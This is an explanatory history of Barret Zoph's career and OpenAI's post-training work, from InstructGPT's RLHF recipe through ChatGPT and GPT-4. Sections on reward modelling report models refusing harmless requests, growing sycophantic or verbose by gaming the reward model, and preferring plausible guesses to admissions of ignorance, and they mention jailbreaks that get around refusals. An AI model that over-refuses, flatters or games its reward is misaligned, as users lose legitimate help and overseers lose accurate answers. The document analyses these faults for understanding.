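# Barret Zoph and post-training at OpenAI, from ChatGPT to GPT-4o

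## Who Barret Zoph is and what post-training does

Barret Zoph is a machine learning researcher who built OpenAI's post-training team with John Schulman, one of the company's founders, and worked there while OpenAI released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers, including whether it follows an instruction, what tone it takes and which requests it declines.

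Zoph joined OpenAI in September 2022 from Google Brain, a research group that Google later merged into Google DeepMind. Zoph had been a research scientist there for six years, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). Zoph left OpenAI in 2024 as Vice President of Research (Post-Training). Zoph's personal home page, *Barret Zoph*, lists the post-training team's work as alignment (making models act as people intend), tool use, evaluations, ChatGPT, search, multi-modality "and much more". Stanford HAI's seminar notice *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025) describes the work more narrowly, as fine-tuning for conversation, dealing with alignment problems and preparing a model for large-scale use. In August 2026 Zoph announced a return to Google as a Vice President of Research at DeepMind.

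### The work at Google Brain

Before Google, Zoph worked on statistical machine translation at the Information Sciences Institute, according to a Stanford HAI biography. He became known for neural architecture search, the use of one neural network to design others. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small "controller" network to write the specification of an image classifier as a string of tokens that gave the filter height, filter width, number of filters, and so on for each layer. Their system then built and trained the classifier, and its accuracy on held-out images determined the controller's reward. Ordinary training cannot pass an accuracy score back through the controller, so Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, in which each update made the choices behind above-average designs more probable. The search tried 12,800 designs,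 training 800 at a time on 800 processors. The best resulting model had an error rate of 3.65 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, which was 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best model of a similar kind.

*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, traces the modern revival of the field to this paper. It also records that a 2018 follow-up by Zoph and others used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues had published the year before. OpenAI later trained its assistants with the same algorithm. In both architecture search and assistant training, a network produces a string of tokens, receives one score for the whole string, and is adjusted to make high-scoring strings more likely. The score in architecture search is a measured accuracy, but for an assistant somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer.

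Zoph's later work at Google dealt with model size. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) replaced some layers of a language model with sets of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and added a router that sends each token to just one expert. Adding experts gives the model more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) without increasing the computation per token. Fedus and colleagues reported pre-training up to seven times faster on the same computing resources and built models with up to a trillion parameters.

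Instruction tuning was the work closest to the OpenAI job. It fine-tunes a language model on a wide range of existing language tasks, each paired with a plain instruction. Zoph co-wrote *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*. A publication list by Jason Wei, who was then also at Google Brain, dates the paper to October 2022, just after Zoph had changed employers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this line of research consistently finds that models tuned this way do better on tasks absent from their training. Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, were pursuing the same goal with different data.

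### Why a base model is a poor assistant

A base model is a model that has only been pre-trained. The best-known example in early 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced more requests instead of an explanation. Its reply, reproduced by The Decoder, began "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6-year-old" and continued with similar requests about relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, replied, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they sent the pictures back to Earth for everyone to see.

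Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses how the text would continue if it appeared on a random web page. On a web page, such a line could easily be one item in a list of exercises, so the most likely continuation is another exercise. The base model therefore does what it was trained to do, but that isn't what the user needs. Ouyang and colleagues also attribute the problem to the gap between predicting text and following instructions "helpfully and safely". They cite *Switch Transformers* among the large models trained to predict text.

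### The InstructGPT recipe

OpenAI was already using a remedy well before Zoph arrived. It gave customers an early InstructGPT in January 2021. A year later, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, which outside developers use to access its models. OpenAI posted the full paper on its site the same day, according to Axios, more than seven months before Zoph joined. The paper's twenty authors include Schulman but not Zoph. Earlier researchers had used the same method in 2019 and 2020 to control the style of generated text and to write summaries.

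OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to supply the human judgement. It chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content and how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers'. The prompts came both from these contractors and from customers who had tried an early version of InstructGPT.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by customers | What labellers added |
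|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | none | 31,144 | Nothing |

The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A labeller reads a prompt and writes the answer that a good assistant would give, and the model trains to imitate these demonstrations. For every token of the human answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, the same loss used for next-word prediction on web pages. Ouyang and colleagues went through the demonstrations sixteen times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people preferred the answers of versions that had trained for longer. How well a model predicted one particular human answer was evidently a poor guide to how much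 people liked the model's own answers.

The next step measures what people like more directly. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on post-training, gives the reason with a literary example: judging which of two poems is better is easy, and writing a masterpiece is hard. Labellers therefore ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The pairs train a reward model, in this case a network of 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. For each pair the loss is

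−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. The term σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the chosen answer.

Suppose a labeller prefers the Moon answer about pictures to the list of further requests, and the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the estimated probability of the labeller's choice, σ(1), is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, the estimated probability falls to 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other with a strength equal to one minus the estimated probability. This is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the reward model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing,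 because only the difference enters the formula. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale afterwards so that the human demonstrations scored zero on average.

Disagreement among labellers limits how accurate a reward model can be. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices 72.4 percent of the time and the remaining labellers' choices 69.6 percent of the time.

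In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model, starting from its SFT version, writes an answer to a customer's prompt, and the reward model scores the answer in place of the labellers. PPO then makes answers that score better than expected more likely and the others less likely. To keep training stable through small steps, PPO's formula gives no added benefit for changing a token's probability by more than about 20 percent in one update.

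Small steps can still add up to a long journey. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model that trains against it for long enough may end up with answers that score well and serve people badly. The quantity that PPO maximises therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the SFT model:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π_SFT(y|x) is its probability under the SFT model, which stays fixed. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ouyang and colleagues set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02.

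Two invented answers of 100 tokens each show the effect. The first has a reward of 1.5, and its tokens are on average 1.1 times as likely as they were under the SFT model. The logarithm of that ratio is about 0.1 per token, or 10 for the whole answer, so the penalty is 0.2 and the net score is 1.3. The second has a higher reward, 2.0, but its tokens are on average 1.5 times as likely as under the SFT model. Its logarithm is about 40 for the whole answer, so the penalty is 0.8 and the net score is 1.2, which is lower than the first answer's.

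Lambert regards this penalty as the main defence against a reward model's errors, and names several faults seen in practice. Answers grow longer because longer answers score well. Models become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. They also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Penalising distance from the SFT model can limit these faults but cannot identify them, and it does not correct faults the SFT model already has.

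RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered much of it by mixing ordinary next-word training on GPT-3's pre-training data into the PPO updates. The largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation to train this way, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

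### What the recipe changed

Labellers compared answers to requests from OpenAI's customers, and preferred those of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answer 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

To test whether the labellers were simply recognising their own taste, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts could also have biased the comparison, because customers had written them for an InstructGPT model, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave much the same result. Both checks drew on a narrow population. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, over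 96 percent of the data was in English, and most comparisons were judged by only one person.

OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. The result does not mean that the small model had more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with models trained in the tradition that Zoph came from. To do this, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic tasks with instructions attached. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 percent of the time and to the T0 version 79 percent. The researchers attribute this to academic datasets favouring tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those made up about 18 percent of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about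 57 percent. The test predates *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, so it doesn't measure that paper's models. It also used prompts from OpenAI's own customers, which favoured training data from the same source.

Gains in honesty and safety were less even. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the source text, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it had no advantage without that request, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic language. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

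Some of InstructGPT's faults came from the labelling. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher.

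They had also told labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, although they reversed that order for the final evaluation. The resulting model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which the researchers thought was perhaps its greatest limitation. The obvious next step was to train it to refuse, but they saw a risk that a model trained this way would also refuse innocent requests.

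### The word "post-training"

Ouyang and colleagues used the terms "fine-tuning" and "alignment". In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University in November, Lambert (2026) traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI and its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The practice has since grown to include reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked automatically, such as solutions to mathematics problems. This check can replace a reward model trained on human preferences. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026.

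## ChatGPT and the start of the post-training team, 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, within three months of Zoph's arrival. It was a free research preview, and the company wanted to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses from users' feedback. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT and trained it with much the same methods. The main change was that the training data now took the form of conversations.

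### From web browsing to chat

Schulman described the project's origins in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. At the time, OpenAI's reinforcement learning work focused mainly on instruction-following models, because customers were already using them. The chat project grew out of WebGPT, which tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. Schulman found that question answering tends to turn into conversation, because people want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. After the first version of WebGPT, it was clear to him that the next should be conversational.

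Google already had two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA. Schulman remembered that they were very good at chat, but that people used them more for fun, with the model playing a character, than for practical jobs such as reworking his code. His group built its assistant on GPT-3.5, which had finished training at the beginning of 2022, and quickly saw that it was good at helping programmers. The assistant could also browse the web, but the group later played this feature down because the model could already answer so much without it. They worked on the assistant for most of the year and let friends and family try it while they considered a public release.

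GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI first fine-tuned it with the instruction-following data and methods. Schulman said the results were occasionally amazing, but the model also made things up and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". With attention on GPT-4, people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while, but the chat group kept working and eventually mixed its own data with the instruction data to get the advantages of both.

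Schulman told Patel that chat worked better partly because labellers understood the task more easily. An instruction model's task was to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which he thought was confusing for both the model and the labeller. With chat, people "had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like". The resulting model had a more coherent personality and behaved sensibly more often. If Schulman is right, ChatGPT's labellers should have agreed with one another more often than the 73 percent that Ouyang and colleagues measured for InstructGPT, but OpenAI's launch page doesn't give a figure.

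Chat also made it easier to teach the model its own limits. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber for the user, although they could do neither. The group wrote examples in which the assistant explained that it lacked such an ability, and mixed them with the rest of the training data. Schulman recalled that "something like 30 examples" were enough, and that the correction carried over to many abilities the examples did not mention. He compared this to an effect he called well known, in which an assistant fine-tuned only on English data also behaves reasonably in Spanish. Schulman gave the number from memory and described no test of how far the correction extended. The episode helps explain his view at the time that fairly simple methods could reduce false statements considerably, though not eliminate them.

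### Training on conversations

For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI had its trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They could see a model's suggestions while writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue. An InstructGPT example has one prompt and one answer, so it fits that format as a two-message conversation.

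In the formulas for InstructGPT, x stood for a prompt and y for the answer. A conversational model can use the same formulas if x stands for everything said so far and y for the assistant's next message. In an example on the launch page, a user writes "just part of it". Because x includes the earlier messages, the model can work out that this refers to a piece of code.

To collect comparisons for the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot and picked one of the chatbot's messages at random. It then generated several alternatives to that message and asked trainers to rank them. All the alternatives answered the same conversation, so the ranking reflected only the quality of the reply. Because the messages were picked at random, trainers judged replies from late in a conversation as well as opening ones.

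OpenAI then trained the model with PPO against the reward model and repeated the process several times. A reward model learns from rankings of answers by one version of the assistant. After PPO changes the assistant, its answers may differ from any that people have ranked, so new rankings are useful. Schulman considered repeated rounds essential. When Patel asked whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, Schulman replied that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close", but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. Even excellent human answers are hard for a model to imitate perfectly. Without reinforcement learning, the outsider would have needed people to edit the model's own outputs over several rounds.

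Schulman also mentioned an instruction-following model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT. It was good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and its own limits. Since both models used reinforcement learning, the conversational data is a likely source of ChatGPT's advantage, although Schulman did not describe an experiment that isolated the data's effect.

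The launch page compares ChatGPT with InstructGPT on one question, about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer accepted the premise and said that Columbus "was very excited to be here". ChatGPT's answer pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted to the modern country. OpenAI chose the example, so it illustrates the intended improvement but can't show how often ChatGPT caught a false premise. The page gives no benchmark scores or preference rates to compare with InstructGPT's.

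### The faults OpenAI admitted

The first limitation OpenAI listed was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote answers that sounded plausible but were wrong or made no sense. The page includes an example that OpenAI did not point out. A user asks why an error in a program never surfaces, and ChatGPT suggests that the program may never close a channel that its parts use to exchange messages, although the user's code contains an instruction to close it.

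OpenAI gave three reasons why such errors were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. And supervised training misled the model because human trainers wrote the demonstrations from their own knowledge, when the best answer depends on what the model has learned.

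Without a source of truth, training can favour a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a reward model gives 1 to an answer that looks right, 0 to one that looks wrong, and 0.4 to an admission of ignorance. If the model detected every mistake, a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right would earn 0.3 on average, so training would favour the admission. If it can't distinguish plausible mistakes from correct answers, a plausible guess earns 1, so training favours the guess.

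Now suppose the reward model does spot mistakes, and the developers make them costlier by scoring a wrong answer −1. With a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. Training would then teach the model to decline a question that it had a 60 percent chance of answering correctly. The developers can move this threshold, but they will still get some wrong answers below certainty and some needless refusals.

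Supervised training has a different problem. Suppose a trainer knows the year a small bridge opened and includes it in a demonstration. If the model never learned that fact in pre-training, imitating the answer teaches it to give a definite year without any basis. If a trainer doesn't know the year and says so, the model may learn to deny knowledge that it has. Careful labelling alone won't solve this, since both trainers answered honestly.

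ChatGPT was also sensitive to wording. It might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the user rephrased it slightly. Repeating the same prompt could also change the result. OpenAI gave no cause. The bridge example suggests one contributing factor, because demonstrations that don't match what the model knows train it inconsistently on when to say it doesn't know.

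OpenAI said ChatGPT was wordy and overused stock phrases, such as reminders that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, because the company's trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive and because the model was over-optimised against the reward model. InstructGPT's drift penalty was meant to limit this over-optimisation.

OpenAI would have liked the model to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. The model usually guessed what the user meant instead, even though the project began partly from the need for clarifying questions. The way OpenAI collected comparisons may have contributed, although the company does not say so. Trainers ranked single messages, and a clarifying question may look less helpful than a full answer, even if it would lead to a better answer one message later.

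OpenAI had tried to make ChatGPT refuse inappropriate requests, but it still sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias. OpenAI used its Moderation API to warn about or block some types of unsafe content, but expected it to miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. The company said RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untrue outputs, but published no measurement with that claim. It asked users to report problems, especially harmful outputs that came up in ordinary use, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

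Schulman later told Patel that RLHF "does feel very safe", because the model is only trying to write something that people will approve of. Training on long tasks with tools worried him more, since a model might do strange things to reach a good final result. The faults of 2022 do not contradict his argument, which is about models acting against people. But several of those faults arose because the model was trained to win approval, and trainers approved of answers that were too long or only sounded correct.

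### Zoph's part

By the time Zoph joined in September, much of this work was already done. GPT-3.5 had finished training and the browsing project had turned into a chat assistant, but GPT-4 still needed a fine-tuning method that made it reliable. The WebGPT paper has eighteen authors, including Schulman but not Zoph, according to the show notes of the podcast TalkRL. Nine of the eighteen are also listed as ChatGPT contributors.

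OpenAI names 87 contributors at the end of the launch page, without roles. Schulman is first and Zoph second. The eleven names from Barret Zoph to Shengjia Zhao are in alphabetical order by first name, but the names after Zhao are not. OpenAI evidently put Schulman first on purpose, since he is the only one out of order in the opening group, while Zoph may be second simply because "Barret" comes before "Christina".

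The break after Zhao is more informative, because it suggests that OpenAI treated the first twelve people as a core group. Those twelve include Zoph, who had been at the company for less than three months, and Liam Fedus, with whom he had written *Switch Transformers*. Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, is thirty-first on the list, and Jan Leike is forty-ninth. The list is therefore evidence that Zoph contributed substantially to the final stage of the project, but it does not show whether he worked on data, reinforcement learning, evaluation or something else. In the part of the 2024 interview about ChatGPT's origins, Schulman says "we" throughout and names no colleague.

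On 6 December 2022, six days after the release, Zoph posted on X about the "first few months" at OpenAI.

The sources agree that Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT. His Stanford HAI biography credits him with this and says he also co-led the post-training team from 2022 to 2024. The team developed models for ChatGPT and the API. The biography does not name the other leader. Zoph is the natural candidate because he left OpenAI as its vice president for post-training and wrote in his farewell note about building the team "from scratch". An undated biography for a talk at UC Berkeley says Schulman "leads a team working on ChatGPT" and RLHF, and does not mention a co-leader. It may describe an earlier arrangement or just omit the other person.

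Schulman spoke to the same podcaster again in September 2026, when he was chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) introduced him as having led the RLHF work that resulted in ChatGPT. The episode's listed topics are current research and forecasts, not the events of 2022.

### The Stanford seminar

Schulman and Zoph presented this history together on 28 January 2025, in a 75-minute seminar at Stanford called "ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training". Both had left OpenAI by then. Stanford HAI listed Schulman as a researcher at Anthropic but still gave Zoph's old OpenAI title. No slides, recording or detailed notes have been found, and the event page links to none, so the abstract is the only available source on what the talk covered.

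According to the abstract, the speakers planned to follow ChatGPT from its first prototypes to a large-scale product and research effort, then discuss the technical and operational difficulties of post-training and some of the solutions. The abstract does not describe those solutions or mention refusals, the collection of human data or particular mistakes. It lists three open problems: ethical considerations, conversational AI's understanding of context, and factual accuracy, which was the first fault OpenAI listed when it released ChatGPT.

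## GPT-4 and its updates, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after the model finished pre-training. Fortune (2023) reported that the company spent about six of those months fine-tuning it for safety and ease of use. Zoph joined OpenAI in September 2022, so he was there for most or all of that work.

### Who did what

OpenAI had listed ChatGPT's contributors without roles. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) groups contributors by area and gives many of them titles. It lists 23 core contributors under "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment", the area that covers post-training. Zoph's title there is "Overall training lead".

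| Role in the credits | Name |
|---|---|
| Overall lead | John Schulman |
| Overall training lead | Barret Zoph |
| Alignment co-leads | Jan Leike, Ryan Lowe |
| Instruction-following data collection lead | Long Ouyang |
| Reward model lead | Shengjia Zhao |
| Refusals and model safety co-leads | Johannes Heidecke, Chong Zhang |
| Human data lead | Wojciech Zaremba |
| Data flywheel lead | Liam Fedus |

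OpenAI does not define these titles, but its longer lists of who worked on what give some clues. The twelve people listed under "Flagship training runs" include Zoph but not Schulman. They probably divided the work so that Schulman directed post-training as a whole and Zoph ran the training itself. Zoph also appears on the lists for datasets, data infrastructure, model safety, refusals and the format that marks who is speaking in a conversation, and on two lists for evaluation. He is not among the fourteen people listed under "Foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work", work that OpenAI had published months before he arrived.

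Other people led much of the work that shaped GPT-4's behaviour. Zhao led the work on the reward model, and Ouyang led the collection of instruction data. Heidecke and Zhang led the work on refusals, to which Zoph and eleven others contributed. Andrea Vallone, in the deployment group, led refusals policy. The credits are good evidence that Zoph led the training that turned GPT-4 into an assistant, but not that he decided what it should refuse.

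Later in 2023 OpenAI published separate credits for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) lists Zoph, without a lead title, among 18 people under deployment, alignment and post-training research.

### What post-training changed

OpenAI said it had fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF. It withheld the model's size, the make-up of its training data and details of its training method, citing competition and safety, but published some comparisons of the model before and after post-training.

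OpenAI compared the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the post-trained model 74.0 percent, so OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability at exams came mainly from pre-training. Thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell, some by a lot. The AP Chemistry score rose from 58.3 to 71.7 percent, while the AP Microeconomics score fell from 90.0 to 76.7 percent. Some of this variation is probably noise, because many exams are short. On the AMC 12, a 25-question mathematics contest, a rise from 20 to 32 percent means three more correct answers. OpenAI left out written answers because the ability to follow instructions gives a model an advantage on them regardless of its knowledge.

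Post-training had a larger effect on truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a public test that pairs questions with attractive false answers, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI saw large improvements after RLHF. The company had not checked whether its RLHF data contained any of the test's questions, so overlap could have inflated the gain.

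GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on OpenAI's own factual tests, which were designed to provoke mistakes. This result is weaker evidence about post-training because the two assistants had different base models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." His colleague Jakub Pachocki thought the model's size and the larger amount of pre-training data contributed to the improvement. Labellers also preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 percent of 5,214 user prompts, but the difference in base models limits this comparison too.

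Post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives an 80 percent probability are right about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI measured this on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities the model assigned to the options A to D. The base model's probabilities were close to its accuracy, but the post-trained model's were much further off.

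OpenAI did not explain the loss, but the two training objectives suggest a reason. Take a question with two options, where the evidence available to the model makes option A correct with probability q, and let p be the probability that the model gives to A. The average loss in pre-training is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q, so pre-training favours honest probabilities. Now suppose that reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

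pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If q is 0.7, a model with p at 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.58, while a model that always chooses A gets 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty on a question it will still get wrong 30% of the time. A penalty for drifting from the SFT model, like InstructGPT's, would weaken this push but not remove it.

### Grading refusals against a rubric

Ouyang and colleagues had worried in 2022 that a model trained to refuse harmful requests would refuse innocent ones too. OpenAI found that its RLHF models sometimes refused or hedged when a request was harmless, and sometimes gave advice on committing crimes. It traced some of both problems to instructions that did not specify clearly enough what labellers should prefer.

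Its remedy was the rule-based reward model, which OpenAI built by giving GPT-4 itself a grading task. The grader receives the assistant's answer, a rubric written by people and, optionally, the user's prompt. One rubric asks it to put the answer into one of four classes:

- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer with disallowed content
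- a safe answer that does not refuse

The grade becomes an extra reward during RLHF, alongside the score from the ordinary reward model. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for not refusing prompts it knew to be safe. A model that refused everything would do badly on the safe prompts, so training had to teach it to tell the two kinds apart.

OpenAI's example of an innocent request is "Where do I find cheap cigarettes?" An early version of GPT-4 replied that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". Under the rubric, this refusal of a safe prompt would earn no reward. The later version declined to endorse smoking but suggested discount tobacco shops and duty-free shops at airports. When asked how to make a bomb, the early version listed general steps and the later one refused.

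With this method, whoever writes the rubric makes some of the decisions that individual labellers would otherwise make. That makes the grading more consistent, but a badly written rule would affect every answer it applied to.

GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it followed OpenAI's policies 29 percent more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, it produced toxic output 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not measure how much of the improvement came from the rubric. It had also added new demonstrations and recruited more than 50 outside experts to attack the model, and it used some of their findings as training data. Users could still get around the refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat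 a model's safety training.

### GPT-4 in March and in June

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 after its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions, which were both still available to developers through the API. The table gives some of the paper's results for GPT-4.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
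| Counting "happy" numbers: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Sensitive questions: answered | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion poll questions: answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code: passed tests as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Code: passed tests after removal of extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% |

The prime-number test drew the most attention. It had 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and each prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version wrote out its reasoning, averaging 638 characters per answer. The June version usually answered only "No", for an average of 3.9 characters. It called almost all of the numbers composite, and since half of them were, it scored just over 50 percent.

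A test with "happy" numbers shows more clearly what had changed. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short range. When Chen and colleagues did not ask for reasoning, the March version was right 27 percent of the time and the June version 32 percent. When they did ask, the March version rose to 83.6 percent and the June version only to 35.2 percent. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had mostly stopped writing out the steps that had made the March version accurate.

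The first version of the study had used only prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that it found an even larger drop in accuracy, from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this did not show a loss of ability. They ran the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". In their view, neither version was testing whether the numbers were prime. For 19,997, the March version listed the possible factors and stated that none divided it, but showed no divisions.

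Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat for an update. Fine-tuning is much cheaper and can bring out or suppress those capabilities, so the two expected updates to change GPT-4's behaviour much more than its capabilities.

The revised study, which tested both primes and composites, supports most of this but suggests that the March version was doing more than guessing. The March version scored 84 percent, while a model that always said "prime" would have scored 50 percent. The two results probably differ because the studies used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30 to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could catch easy cases, such as 16,450, which it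 correctly rejected as even, and 9,175, which it correctly rejected as a multiple of 5.

The code results illustrate the distinction between capability and behaviour. The June version wrote better programs, but it wrapped them in formatting marks that display code neatly in a chat window, although the prompt asked for code only. Those marks stop a program from running if other software passes it on unchanged. In a test of multi-step questions, however, software that required a particular answer format got the right result 37.8 percent of the time with the June version, up from 1.2 percent with the March version, partly because the March version had failed to follow the format.

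Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a change in the model's behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability to someone who has built a product on it. OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. According to Scientific American, the company said in July 2023 that most of its measurements had improved but that performance on some tasks might get worse. Software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined, and thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

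OpenAI did not explain the changes. Kapoor suggested that the fine-tuning data might have contained fewer primes and more composites after March, which would have changed the model's default answer. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thought that safety training might have had the side effect of making the model give shorter answers about mathematics. Outsiders could not test either idea without the data. The GPT-4 credits date from March and do not show who prepared the June version.

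### Complaints of "lazy" answers

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within a week. On 23 November, after Altman's return, Zoph posted on X about the company and its mission, which he has rarely discussed in public.

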